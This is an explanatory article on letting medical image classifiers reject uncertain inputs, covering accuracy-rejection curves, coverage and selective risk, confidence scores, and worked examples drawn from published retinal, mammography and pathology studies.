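# Letting medical image models reject inputs: accuracy-versus-rejection curves and how to choose a rejection rate

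## What it means for a model to reject an image

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In medical imaging, the inputs are photographs or scans and the classes are usually diagnoses. An ordinary classifier returns an answer for every image, including those it is likely to get wrong. A classifier with a reject option returns no answer when its confidence is low, and a clinic can pass that image to a person. Researchers also call this selective classification, selective prediction or abstention, and "learning to defer" when the method takes account of the person who will read the image instead. Rejecting more images usually leaves fewer errors among the remaining answers but gives human readers more work. The accuracy-rejection curve shows this trade-off by plotting accuracy on the images the model classifies against the share it rejects.

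In *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a system of this kind for photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They trained a neural network on 6,016 photographs in nine categories: normal eyes and eight conditions, including glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy. For each new photograph, the network computes an amount of evidence for every category and an uncertainty score equal to 9 / (total evidence + 9). The score is 1 when there is no evidence for any category and falls towards 0 as the total evidence increases. They used separate validation photographs to choose a threshold of 0.1158, which corresponds to a total evidence of about 69. The network's diagnosis stands if the score is below this threshold; otherwise, an ophthalmologist should read the photograph.

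The system flagged 9.75% of the 2,010 test photographs, or about 196. The network's average F1 score was 97.29% on all the photographs and 99.55% on those it did not flag. The F1 score combines how many cases of a disease the network finds with how often it is right when it names that disease. But the network had classified about 162 of the 196 flagged photographs correctly, so an ophthalmologist would read all 196 and could correct about 34 errors.

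### The basic quantities

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 retinal photographs with known diagnoses and a model that labels each one "diabetic retinopathy" or "no diabetic retinopathy". When the model classifies all of them, it gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The clinic then sets a confidence threshold of 0.70, and the model rejects the 200 photographs that fall below it. Of the 800 it still classifies, it gets 24 wrong.

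In the formulas below, x is an image, n is the number of images, and p_k(x) is the probability the model assigns to class k. The probabilities for one image add up to 1.

| Term | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | f(x) = the class k with the largest p_k(x) | "diabetic retinopathy", for a photograph where that class has probability 0.62 |
| Confidence score | s(x) = the largest p_k(x) | 0.62 for the same photograph |
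| Threshold | t: accept x if s(x) ≥ t, reject x if s(x) < t | 0.70, so the model rejects this photograph |
| Accepted set | A = all images with s(x) ≥ t | 800 photographs |
| Coverage | (size of A) / n | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Rejection rate | 1 − coverage | 20% |
| Selective risk | (errors in A) / (size of A) | 24 / 800 = 3% |

Accuracy on the accepted images is 1 minus the selective risk. Here it is 97%, compared with 90% when the model accepts every image. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the same threshold rule on the largest class probability. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) define coverage as the probability that the system accepts an input, and selective risk as the expected loss on the inputs it accepts. We estimate these population values from counts on a test set.

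A model can use other confidence scores instead of the largest probability. Some systems, including the retinal system, use an uncertainty score and reject inputs above a threshold instead of below one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) treats the confidence score as the inverse of the uncertainty score, so the two differ only in direction.

For rejection, the order in which the confidence score ranks the images matters most. Wrong answers should tend to score lower than right ones, but a score of 0.9 need not mean that the model is right nine times in ten (a property called calibration). *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) reports better ranking despite worse calibration. The study compared the better of two neural networks with an average of both on 917 images of cervical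 cells. The averaged model was worse calibrated, and the study detected no significant difference in accuracy. Yet the averaged model made no errors on its most confident 72.8% of predictions, compared with 18.3% for the single network. This measure is unstable because a single confident mistake ends the error-free range, but it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to calibration.

Some papers put the rejection rate on the horizontal axis and others put coverage there, which mirrors the curve. The clinic's threshold sits at 0.2 on a rejection axis and at 0.8 on a coverage axis. Full coverage, where the model answers everything, is at the left edge of a rejection plot and the right edge of a coverage plot. The vertical axis also varies. Albzour and Lam plot error against coverage, and such a curve normally rises to the right because the model answers harder images as coverage increases. An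 accuracy-rejection curve for the same model also normally rises to the right, because the model rejects those images as the rejection rate increases. Readers comparing figures from two papers should first find the point of full coverage.

### Three reasons to reject an input

Some images are ambiguous. An early sign of disease can look much like a healthy variation, and two experienced readers may disagree about it. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call rejecting such cases ambiguity rejection and give two causes of the ambiguity. The image may lack the information needed to settle the diagnosis, or the type of model may be too simple to capture the pattern that would settle it. More training data of the same sort fixes neither problem. A low largest class probability is meant to identify ambiguous cases, since a model that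 cannot separate two classes tends to divide its probability between them.

Other images are unlike the training data because they show a disease that the training set left out, come from an unfamiliar scanner, or don't show the right organ. Hendrickx and colleagues call rejecting such images novelty rejection. Class probabilities are a weaker guide here because they have to add up to 1 over the classes the model knows, so an image of an unknown disease can still receive a high probability for a known one. *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2022), a review of 130 papers on medical images, puts the distinction in terms of two kinds of uncertainty. Class probabilities reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise and overlap in the data, but not epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. To estimate epistemic uncertainty,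 researchers train several networks and measure how far they disagree, or run one network many times with random parts switched off. They can also measure directly how far an image lies from the training images.

Poor image quality is the third reason to reject an image, and it overlaps with the other two. Blur can make an image ambiguous by hiding the detail that separates two diagnoses, and a severe artefact can make an image unlike anything in the training set. The direct way to detect poor quality is with a separate quality score. Because this score doesn't use the classifier's output, it can filter images before they reach the classifier, a design that Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector. Such a filter is simple to add to an existing model, but it cannot detect when a sharp, well-lit photograph is difficult for the classifier.

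*MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026), a glaucoma screening system, keeps three signals separate when deciding whether to reject an image: 1 minus the largest class probability, an image-quality risk score, and a measure of how far the image departs from the training data. Zhan argues that confidence alone is a fragile basis for triage because poor image quality and unfamiliar inputs can make the confidence score itself unreliable.

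Wang and colleagues took the opposite course and asked one uncertainty score to do all three jobs. They applied the same threshold to several collections of images:

| Test images | Number | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the nine training categories | 2,010 | 9.75% |
| The same categories, with early or ambiguous signs | 3,716 | 47.55% |
| Photographs too poor for clinical use | 1,066 | 89.40% |
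| Retinal diseases outside the nine categories | 1,380 | 86.67% |
| Ordinary photographs, not of eyes | 17,125 | 96.18% |

The score clearly responds to all three problems, but the system still accepts some images with each. It accepted 13.33% of the photographs in the fourth row, or about 184 patients' images, and got every one wrong because the network has no category for the disease shown. It also rejected ambiguous photographs that the network had diagnosed correctly, and these made up nearly two thirds of the ambiguous photographs it rejected.

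Wang and colleagues also tested entropy, a measure of how evenly a standard classifier spreads its probability over the classes. They warn that entropy can be low for unfamiliar images, which would let a confident error pass. But in one collection of 502 photographs, entropy detected slightly more of the unfamiliar diseases than their purpose-built score did. Knowing what a score is designed to catch is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on each kind of image a clinic expects to see.

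### After the rejection

A rejection leaves the patient without a diagnosis, and the sensible next step depends on why the model rejected the image. An ambiguous photograph goes to a human reader, perhaps a specialist. A technician can retake an overexposed photograph while the patient is still in the chair. If the problem is clouding inside the eye, a second photograph will be spoiled too, so the patient needs an examination or another kind of scan. *A Hierarchical Deep Learning Architecture for Diagnosing Retinal Diseases* describes a workflow that starts with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in cross-section, and specifies when the clinic must also take a retinal photograph. The workflow grades diabetic retinopathy from the OCT scan alone only if a quality score reaches 0.8, as it did in 96.1% of held-out cases.

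Accuracy on the accepted set does not depend on what happens to the rejected images. In the clinic's example, the model is right on 97% of the photographs it answers, and the other 200 go to a human reader. If that reader misreads 20 of them, the clinic makes 44 errors in total, compared with the model's original 100. If the reader misreads 80, the clinic makes 104 errors, and patients are worse off than before.

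Readers may well make many errors on the images a model rejects, because people may find the same images hard. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues showed 198 people wildlife-camera pictures that a model had declined to classify and asked whether each contained an animal. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the model, and 61.9% of the time when they were told that it had deferred. When they did not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures it had classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. The participants were members of the public looking at savannah scenes, so these percentages do not carry over to radiologists. They are still a reason to measure readers' accuracy on rejected images instead of assuming it matches their usual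 accuracy. Few researchers have done so. According to *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026), which used annotations from real readers of medical images, the standard practice is to simulate the human.

A model's performance on the images it accepts can overstate how much it improves screening. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) let a model decide the mammograms it was confident about and used the radiologists' recorded decisions for the rest. They measured the model by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, the probability that it ranks a random cancer case above a random normal one. On data from two new screening sites, this was 0.951 for all examinations and 0.982 for those the model kept. The combined system found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers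 than a single radiologist and correctly cleared 1.0 percentage points more of the healthy women. These gains are much smaller than the 0.982 might suggest, because the radiologists were already good and still read the difficult cases.

An accurate prediction can also be of little use. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, but knowing about the 30% risk might completely change the patient's care.

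To learn whether patients benefit, a study has to count outcomes for all of them. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) did this for 461,818 women in Germany in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Their software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, though radiologists still read them, and it warned radiologists when they passed over an examination it had rated highly suspicious. Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustment, but its denominator includes every woman regardless of the model's confidence.

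### From character recognition to medical images

The reject option predates medical image classifiers by several decades. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters blurred by worn print or electrical noise, and looked for the design with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow's design had one channel for each character and one for rejection. In 1970 Chow published a general account of the trade-off between errors and rejections, with an optimal rule for when to reject. Researchers continued to use the idea in character recognition. At a conference organised by NIST, the US standards institute, competing systems submitted confidence scores with their answers, and the organisers plotted each system's error rate against its rejection rate.

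In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener put the trade-off in its modern form, as one between risk and coverage. Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep neural networks in 2017. As *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) recounts, they showed how a threshold on the largest class probability can, with high probability, keep the error rate within a chosen limit. Also in 2017, Leibig, Allken and colleagues applied rejection to retinal photographs in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, plotting accuracy against the share of images their network kept.

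Adoption since then has been uneven. Albzour and Lam reviewed a decade of work on their set of cervical cell images, one of the most widely used in the field. They found that almost all the studies reported accuracy, but none reported the effect of letting the model abstain.

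## Drawing the curve step by step

Drawing an accuracy-rejection curve requires no further training. It takes a set of labelled images that the model did not see in training, the model's answer for each one, and a confidence score. The steps are:

1. Mark each answer right or wrong, and sort the images from most to least confident.
2. Compute accuracy on all of them. This is the point at a rejection rate of zero.
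3. Remove the least confident image and recompute accuracy on the rest.
4. Repeat until one image remains, and plot each accuracy against the share of images removed.

Rejecting images shrinks the set used to compute the average but doesn't change the model's answers. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) computed the error rate for accepted sets of every size, from one image to all 1,000 in a test set. Removing images in blocks gives a coarser curve that a reader can check by hand.

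Suppose the clinic with 1,000 retinal photographs tries a second model. It also gets 900 right and 100 wrong, but its confidence score is worse at ranking wrong answers below right ones. The clinic sorts the photographs by confidence into ten bands of 100. From the most confident band to the least, the bands contain 3, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 16, 24 and 34 errors.

| Rejection rate | Photographs accepted | Errors in the least confident 100 of these | Errors in the accepted set | Accuracy |
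|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 34 | 100 | 90.0% |
| 10% | 900 | 24 | 66 | 92.7% |
| 20% | 800 | 16 | 42 | 94.75% |
| 30% | 700 | 10 | 26 | 96.3% |
| 40% | 600 | 6 | 16 | 97.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 3 | 10 | 98.0% |
| 60% | 400 | 2 | 7 | 98.25% |
| 70% | 300 | 1 | 5 | 98.3% |
| 80% | 200 | 1 | 4 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 3 | 3 | 97.0% |

At a rejection rate of 20%, this model leaves 42 errors, compared with 24 for the first, although the two are equally accurate when neither rejects any inputs. The gains also shrink quickly. The first 100 rejections remove 34 errors and raise accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, while the sixth 100 remove 3 errors and raise it by a quarter of a point. Rejecting a band raises accuracy only if its error rate is higher than the accepted set's, which is no longer the case beyond a rejection rate of 70%.

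### Random rejection and the oracle

A curve is easier to judge between two reference lines. The lower one shows accuracy when the clinic rejects photographs at random. Random rejection removes right and wrong answers in proportion, so expected accuracy stays at 90% at every rejection rate. Of 200 photographs chosen at random, about 20 would be errors. The 200 rejected using the model's score include 58 errors, nearly three times as many, and 142 photographs that the model had read correctly.

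The upper line is the oracle curve, which rejects every wrong answer before any right one. If a model's accuracy at full coverage is a, the oracle's accuracy at rejection rate r is a / (1 − r) until it reaches 100%. For the clinic, that gives 94.7% at a 5% rejection rate and 100% from 10% onwards. Nobody can run an oracle, because it needs the correct diagnoses in advance, but it shows how much of the remaining error better ranking could remove without changing the classifier.

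Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, turn the distance from the oracle into a single number:

area = ∫ from 0 to 0.8 of (oracle accuracy − model accuracy) dr

A perfect ranking scores 0. From the ten points in the table, the clinic's model scores about 0.025, compared with 0.075 for random rejection. Dividing the model's score by 0.8 gives its average shortfall in accuracy, about 3 percentage points. Khalin and colleagues stop at 80% rejection because each error affects accuracy more as fewer images remain, and because a model that rejects most of its inputs is of little use. Other summaries, including AURC and AUGRC, measure the area under an error curve instead.

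### Ties, patients with several images, and folds

No threshold can separate two images with the same score, and such ties are common with some scores. Leibig and colleagues, for example, ran their network repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout) and used the standard deviation of the predictions as the uncertainty. An image that gets the same prediction in every run has an uncertainty of exactly zero, and a test set may contain many such images.

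Suppose the clinic's 20% rejection mark falls in the middle of 40 photographs with the same score, 8 of which the model misclassified. The clinic would accept 20 of the 40, and which 20 it accepts could change accuracy by a percentage point. Sorting software often keeps tied rows in file order, which can distort the curve if the file lists healthy patients first. A safer method is to plot points only where the score changes, so that the clinic rejects tied images together.

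Counting photographs on the curve is a problem when patients have several images, because a clinic refers patients. If the model rejects 20% of photographs and every patient has two, one of each eye, then between 20% and 40% of patients will have at least one rejected, or 36% if rejections in the two eyes are independent. A curve for patients needs one prediction and one confidence score per patient, such as the lower of the scores for the two photographs.

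Images from one patient also tend to resemble each other, so they should not be divided between the training and test data. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of brain tumour scans, grouped its splits by patient or by duplicate image. Other classifiers had reached higher accuracies, 98–99%, on the same family of public data, but their splits were not grouped this way. Grouping by patient isn't always possible. The 5,000 thyroid images that Sadib and colleagues used for development had no patient identifiers. They searched for duplicate and near-duplicate files and found none, but they could not rule out that some of the images came from the same person.

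Small datasets bring a third complication. Researchers often divide the data into five parts, called folds, then train a model on four folds and test it on the fifth, repeating this until every image has one test prediction. Sorting all the predictions together may be misleading because they come from five models, and a score of 0.95 from one may not mean the same as 0.95 from another.

Albzour and Lam calculated AURC both ways for the 917 cervical cell images, after rescaling the confidence scores separately in each fold. AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, and lower is better.

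| Model | Mean of the five folds | All folds pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Average of two networks | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

Averaging two networks cuts the area by 52% if we compare fold by fold and by 72% if we pool the predictions from all folds. Albzour and Lam base their statistical claims on the separate folds, which is the safer choice, but they measured the wide gap between the two models' error-free ranges on pooled predictions. Inflated scores in one fold could have made the single network's first error appear earlier, so part of that gap may come from pooling. Sadib and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing a curve for each fold. When they pooled, they first replaced every score with its percentile rank within its own fold.

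### How uncertain each point is

Every point on the curve is an estimate from a limited number of images. The bootstrap is the usual way to put an interval around it. The researcher draws 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 available, allowing repeats, and recomputes the whole curve. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the accuracies at each rejection rate as the interval. If patients have several images, the researcher should draw patients instead and include all their images, since two similar eyes from one patient carry less information than two unrelated eyes. If the data are split into folds, the researcher should draw within each fold.

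For the clinic, the intervals would be roughly 88–92% with nothing rejected, 93–96% at a rejection rate of 20%, 97–100% at 70% and 93–100% at 90%. The interval narrows slightly at first because rejection removes errors, and measured accuracy varies less when errors are rare. It then widens as fewer images remain. With only 100 photographs left, each error changes accuracy by one percentage point.

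The size of the test set matters just as much at the end of the curve where no images are rejected. Leibig and colleagues computed intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples on two collections of retinal photographs. There, the interval around the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.007 wide on 53,576 photographs and 0.027 wide on 1,200.

### Two published curves

The larger of those two collections came from a public competition on diabetic retinopathy. Leibig and colleagues trained a network on the competition's training photographs to separate healthy eyes from eyes with mild or worse disease. For each test photograph, they made 100 predictions with dropout and averaged them to get the diagnosis.

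Accuracy rose steadily as the network referred more photographs. At a referral rate of 20%, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% for random referral. With such a large test set, the intervals around the two lines separated before 2% of the photographs had been referred. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve rose from 0.889 with no referral to 0.918 at 30%. On the 1,200 photographs from a different source, Messidor, it rose from 0.936 to 0.968. The most uncertain photographs were mainly of eyes graded just on either side of the line between healthy and diseased, where one would expect a model to make more mistakes.

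The second curve comes from *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides* by Neto, Montezuma and colleagues (2024). They trained a network to sort slides of bowel tissue into three grades: no abnormal growth, low-grade lesions and high-grade lesions. They used 8,587 slides for training, 1,009 for validation and 900 for testing. Their confidence score was the probability of the predicted grade. The error counts below follow from the published accuracies.

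| Rejection rate | Accuracy | Slides accepted | Errors, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.44% | 900 | 59 |
| 4% | about 95% | 864 | 44 |
| 16% | 97.27% | 756 | 21 |
| 50% | 99.48% | 450 | 2 or 3 |

The first 36 rejected slides contain about 15 errors, so a pathologist reading them would correct two in five. The next 108 contain about 23, or one in five, and the 306 after that contain about 18, or one in seventeen. A laboratory can judge the work involved better from these yields than from the accuracies.

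The accuracy at the start of this curve may be too high. The network initially disagreed with the reference diagnosis on 81 slides. Pathologists reviewed those slides without seeing the earlier labels and agreed with the network on 22 of them, so Neto and colleagues corrected those labels. The corrections raised accuracy from 91.0% to 93.44%, a larger gain than rejecting 4% of the slides produced. Nobody reviewed the 819 slides on which the network and the reference agreed, though some of those labels may also be wrong, so the review could only raise the measured accuracy.

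### Which confidence score to sort by

The curve depends on the score used to sort the inputs, and researchers have proposed many. The simplest is the largest class probability. Entropy, −Σ p log p, uses all the probabilities. Other scores measure how much several networks disagree, for instance by the variance of their predictions. The score can also come from a learned rejector, a second model trained to predict when the first is wrong.

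Three imaginary photographs show how these scores differ. Five networks each estimate the probability of disease:

| Photograph | The five estimates | Largest probability, after averaging | Entropy, after averaging | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 |

The largest probability and entropy both rank C as the most confident and tie A with B. With two classes they always produce the same order, because the larger probability determines the smaller one. With three or more classes they can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 have a higher maximum than 0.55, 0.45 and 0, but also a higher entropy. Variance is high for B, where the networks disagree, but low for both A and C, although all five networks give A a probability near 0.5. A system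 that rejected on variance alone would therefore accept A. This may partly explain why Sadib and colleagues found that the largest probability ranked errors better than mutual information, another measure of disagreement.

The simplest score, the probability of the predicted class, has done well in broad comparisons. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs, and trained most of the models five times from different random starts. All the scores detected errors better than chance, but none of the more elaborate ones consistently beat the simplest. Similarly, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) found in a large benchmark of image classifiers that a score taken directly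 from the class probabilities was the best method overall.

Extra signals can even do harm. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared entropy with a score that combines three signals, on 10,000 test images of which the classifier got 708 wrong:

| Coverage | Errors accepted using entropy | Errors accepted using three signals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 34 |
| 70% | 43 | 111 |
| 80% | 98 | 171 |
| 90% | 281 | 286 |

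The two scores look equal if compared only at 90% coverage, but at 50% coverage the combined score lets through four times as many errors as the other.

The simplest score can fail badly. When Leibig and colleagues switched dropout off and sorted photographs by the entropy of a single prediction, referring up to about 30% of them worked worse than referring at random on the task of detecting mild disease. The 100 repeated predictions worked well on the same task. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* also reported a usable score from repeated predictions, with about 98% accuracy at 95% coverage, where a confidence output that needed less computation had collapsed. The simplest score is still a good default, but a clinic should compare it with the random line on its own images before relying on it.

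A group of networks is usually more accurate than one network, which raises the whole curve. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that the group's confidence score can therefore seem better even when it is no better at ranking errors. For example, a model that is 95% accurate but has an uninformative confidence score produces a flat line at 95%. At a rejection rate of 20%, that line is still above the clinic's 94.75%. A fair comparison of confidence scores holds the classifier fixed or measures each model against its own oracle.

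Still, combining networks sometimes improves the ranking itself. When Albzour and Lam averaged the predictions of two networks, the pair made 25 errors on the 917 cell images, compared with 31 for the better network alone. AURC halved, which is more than a one-fifth drop in errors can explain, and it fell in all five folds. They still used the largest probability as the score, so the benefit came from averaging the predictions rather than from a more elaborate scoring formula.

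In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains from a learned rejector. They trained a small network, called a gate, on held-out images where they knew which answers of an ensemble (a group of networks) were wrong. The gate takes two numbers for each image and estimates the probability of an error. Across twelve medical datasets, they report that it reduced AURC by an average of 68.2% compared with the ensemble's largest probability.

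That average covers very different cases. With five networks, the gate reduced AURC from 0.0009 to 0.0008 on a set of COVID-19 chest X-rays, and from 0.0334 to 0.0089 on head CT scans. The head CT result is weak evidence for a nearly fourfold improvement because the test set appears to be small. Every rejection rate reported for it is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 scans. If so, the standard score rejected five scans and left two errors among the remaining 25, while the gate rejected two and left two errors among 28, a difference of three referrals.

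It is also unclear what new information the gate receives. Its inputs are the largest probability and the entropy, both taken from the averaged prediction. Nguyen Hong and colleagues describe the entropy as a measure of disagreement, but it is identical for photographs A and B above. On a task with two classes, the largest probability determines the entropy, so the second input adds no information. The gate could then improve the ranking only by placing some less confident answers above more confident ones, and establishing such a pattern would take many more test cases.

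Khalin and colleagues did add new information, in the form of disagreement between human experts. One of their tasks was to decide from photographs of blood-typing tests whether red cells had clumped together. Six experts had voted on each photograph. The researchers trained one ensemble on the correct answers, then made a copy and trained it further to predict the experts' average vote. The uncertainty of an image is the sum of two parts:

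uncertainty = variance of the first ensemble's predictions + average of q(1 − q) over the second ensemble

Here q is a network's prediction of the average vote. The second part is largest when q is 0.5, meaning the network predicts an even split among the experts. The table gives the area between each method's curve and the oracle's curve up to 80% rejection, multiplied by 1,000.

| Score | Use of expert votes | Area × 1,000 |
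|---|---|---|
| Largest probability, one network | None | 5.11 |
| Variance across an ensemble | None | 4.89 |
| Entropy and mutual information | None | 4.00 |
| Repeated predictions with dropout | None | 5.67 |
| Repeated predictions on altered copies of the image | None | 6.96 |
| Two ensembles, one trained on votes | During training | 2.18 |
| First ensemble plus the real votes on each test image | During testing | 2.37 |

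Without expert votes, the best of these scores reduced the area by 22%, and two of them did worse than the simplest score. With expert votes in training, the area fell by 57%. The absolute gain is modest because the classifier was already accurate. Averaged over rejection rates up to 80%, accuracy is 0.64 percentage points below the oracle's with the simplest score and 0.27 points below with the best score trained on votes. Whether that gain justifies two ensembles and several votes per training image depends on how serious each remaining error is.

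The quality of the votes mattered more than their number. When Khalin and colleagues replaced the second ensemble with one expert's votes at a time, the area ranged from 2.49 for the best expert to 6.64 for the worst, whose votes gave a worse result than the simplest score. The three most accurate experts together gave a better result than all six.

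## Choosing what to plot and how to sum it up

The vertical axis usually shows accuracy, but accuracy gives a missed disease and a false alarm equal weight. Most people in a screening programme are healthy, so a model can become more accurate on the images it keeps while detecting a smaller share of the diseased cases among them.

### When accuracy rises and sensitivity falls

Suppose 100 of the clinic's 1,000 photographs, each from a different patient, show diabetic retinopathy. With no rejection, the model from the ten-band table finds 80 of them, misses 20 and raises 80 false alarms, for a total of 100 errors. The clinic then rejects the 300 photographs with the lowest confidence.

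| | No rejection | 30% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs accepted | 1,000 | 700 |
| Diseased photographs accepted | 100 | 30 |
| Disease found | 80 | 18 |
| Disease missed | 20 | 12 |
| False alarms | 80 | 14 |

Accuracy in the accepted set rises from 90% to 96.3%, but sensitivity, the share of diseased photographs in which the model detects the disease, falls from 80% to 60%. Sensitivity falls because the model is most confident about plainly healthy eyes, so the 300 rejected photographs include 70 of the 100 diseased ones. The model had classified 62 of those 70 correctly, but with low confidence. It classifies 12 of the remaining 30 diseased photographs as healthy with high confidence.

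Patients are not necessarily worse off. The model now wrongly clears 12 people with the disease instead of 20, and a human reader sees the other 8. Which figure to quote depends on the question:

| Question | No rejection | 30% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the model's answer right? (accuracy) | 90% | 96.3% |
| When the model reads a diseased photograph, how often does it find the disease? (sensitivity in the accepted set) | 80% | 60% |
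| When the model reports no disease, how often is it wrong? | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| What share of all diseased patients does the model wrongly clear? | 20% | 12% |
| What share of all diseased patients goes to a reader? | 0% | 70% |

A clinic that wants the model to clear healthy patients unaided should start with the share of all diseased patients, including those the model rejects, that it wrongly clears. The rejection rate should be reported beside this figure, because rejecting every patient would bring it to zero. Sensitivity among accepted patients matters to a clinic that has read about "80% sensitivity" in a trial without rejection and expects the same for the patients the model accepts.

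The F1 score falls too, from 0.615 to 0.581, because it does not count healthy patients correctly cleared. The same can happen with real data. VesselMNIST3D, part of the public MedMNIST collection of small medical images, contains three-dimensional images of brain vessels, some with an aneurysm (a bulge in the vessel wall). Rejecting the most uncertain third of these images raised one network's accuracy from 90.8% to 95.3% but lowered its F1 score from 0.657 to 0.488. At 95.3% accuracy, the average F1 over the two classes is exactly 0.488 when the F1 for aneurysms is zero, so the network seems to have correctly identified no aneurysms among the images it kept.

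A rising F1 score doesn't guarantee that a network recognizes the rarer class either. On AdrenalMNIST3D, a set of adrenal gland images, rejecting two thirds of the images raised the same network's accuracy from 75.5% to 94.0% and its F1 from 0.443 to 0.485. But 0.485 is again the score of a network that correctly identifies no images from the rarer class. Only a count of the diseased cases found and missed would have shown this failure.

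### Which cases the model keeps

Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, traced the problem to the mix of classes in the accepted set. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). One of their datasets records whether borrowers later got into financial distress, and 6.7% did. They compared the usual rule, which rejects cases whose highest class probability is low, with a rule designed to protect AUC.

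| Rule | Target coverage | Accuracy | AUC | Distressed borrowers in the accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 99% | 94.2% | 0.861 | 6.3% |
| Largest class probability | 75% | 98.0% | 0.738 | 2.1% |
| Designed for AUC | 99% | 93.8% | 0.869 | 6.7% |
| Designed for AUC | 75% | 93.9% | 0.904 | 6.8% |

The 98.0% accuracy is only slightly better than the 97.9% you would get by calling every accepted borrower safe, because only 2.1% of them were in distress.

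With two classes, the usual rule rejects cases whose estimated probability of distress is near 0.5. When distress is rare, few borrowers score that high, and those who do include many of the people the lender most needs to identify. The rule designed for AUC instead rejects cases in the range where the two groups' scores overlap, which can lie well below 0.5. Pugnana and Ruggieri proved that, within certain bounds, rejecting a case raises the AUC measured on the sample regardless of the case's class. However, accuracy barely improves with this rule.

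The usual rule can also raise AUC, as it did on census data where about a quarter of people belonged to the rarer class: AUC rose from 0.928 to 0.958 over the same range of coverage. But the shift in class mix is common. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, measured it by dividing the rarer class's share of the accepted set by its share of all cases. They tested 18 methods on seven datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of cases. At 70% coverage, the average ratio was below 0.50 for 11 methods, and only the two methods designed for AUC kept it close to 1.

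The clinic's ratio is 0.43, since disease makes up 4.3% of the accepted photographs and 10% of all photographs. A low ratio can be acceptable, because a clinic with good readers may be glad to send them most of the diseased patients, but it means that the accuracy curve describes a healthier group at each step. Pugnana and colleagues correct for this by dividing the model's error rate by that of a rule that always predicts the more common class. At 30% rejection, the clinic's model makes 26 errors, and calling every accepted photograph healthy would produce 30. This error ratio falls only from 1.00 to 0.87, a much smaller improvement than the rise in accuracy suggests.

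### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers who compare many methods usually want one number for each curve. AURC averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. AUGRC does the same for the generalised risk, which divides the accepted errors by the number of all images instead of the accepted ones:

AURC = ∫ from 0 to 1 of R(c) dc  and  AUGRC = ∫ from 0 to 1 of G(c) dc

Here c is coverage, R(c) is the selective risk and G(c) = c × R(c) is the generalised risk. For the clinic's ten bands:

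| Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 4 | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 5 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 7 | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 10 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 16 | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 26 | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 42 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 66 | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| **Mean** | | **3.9%** | **2.8%** |

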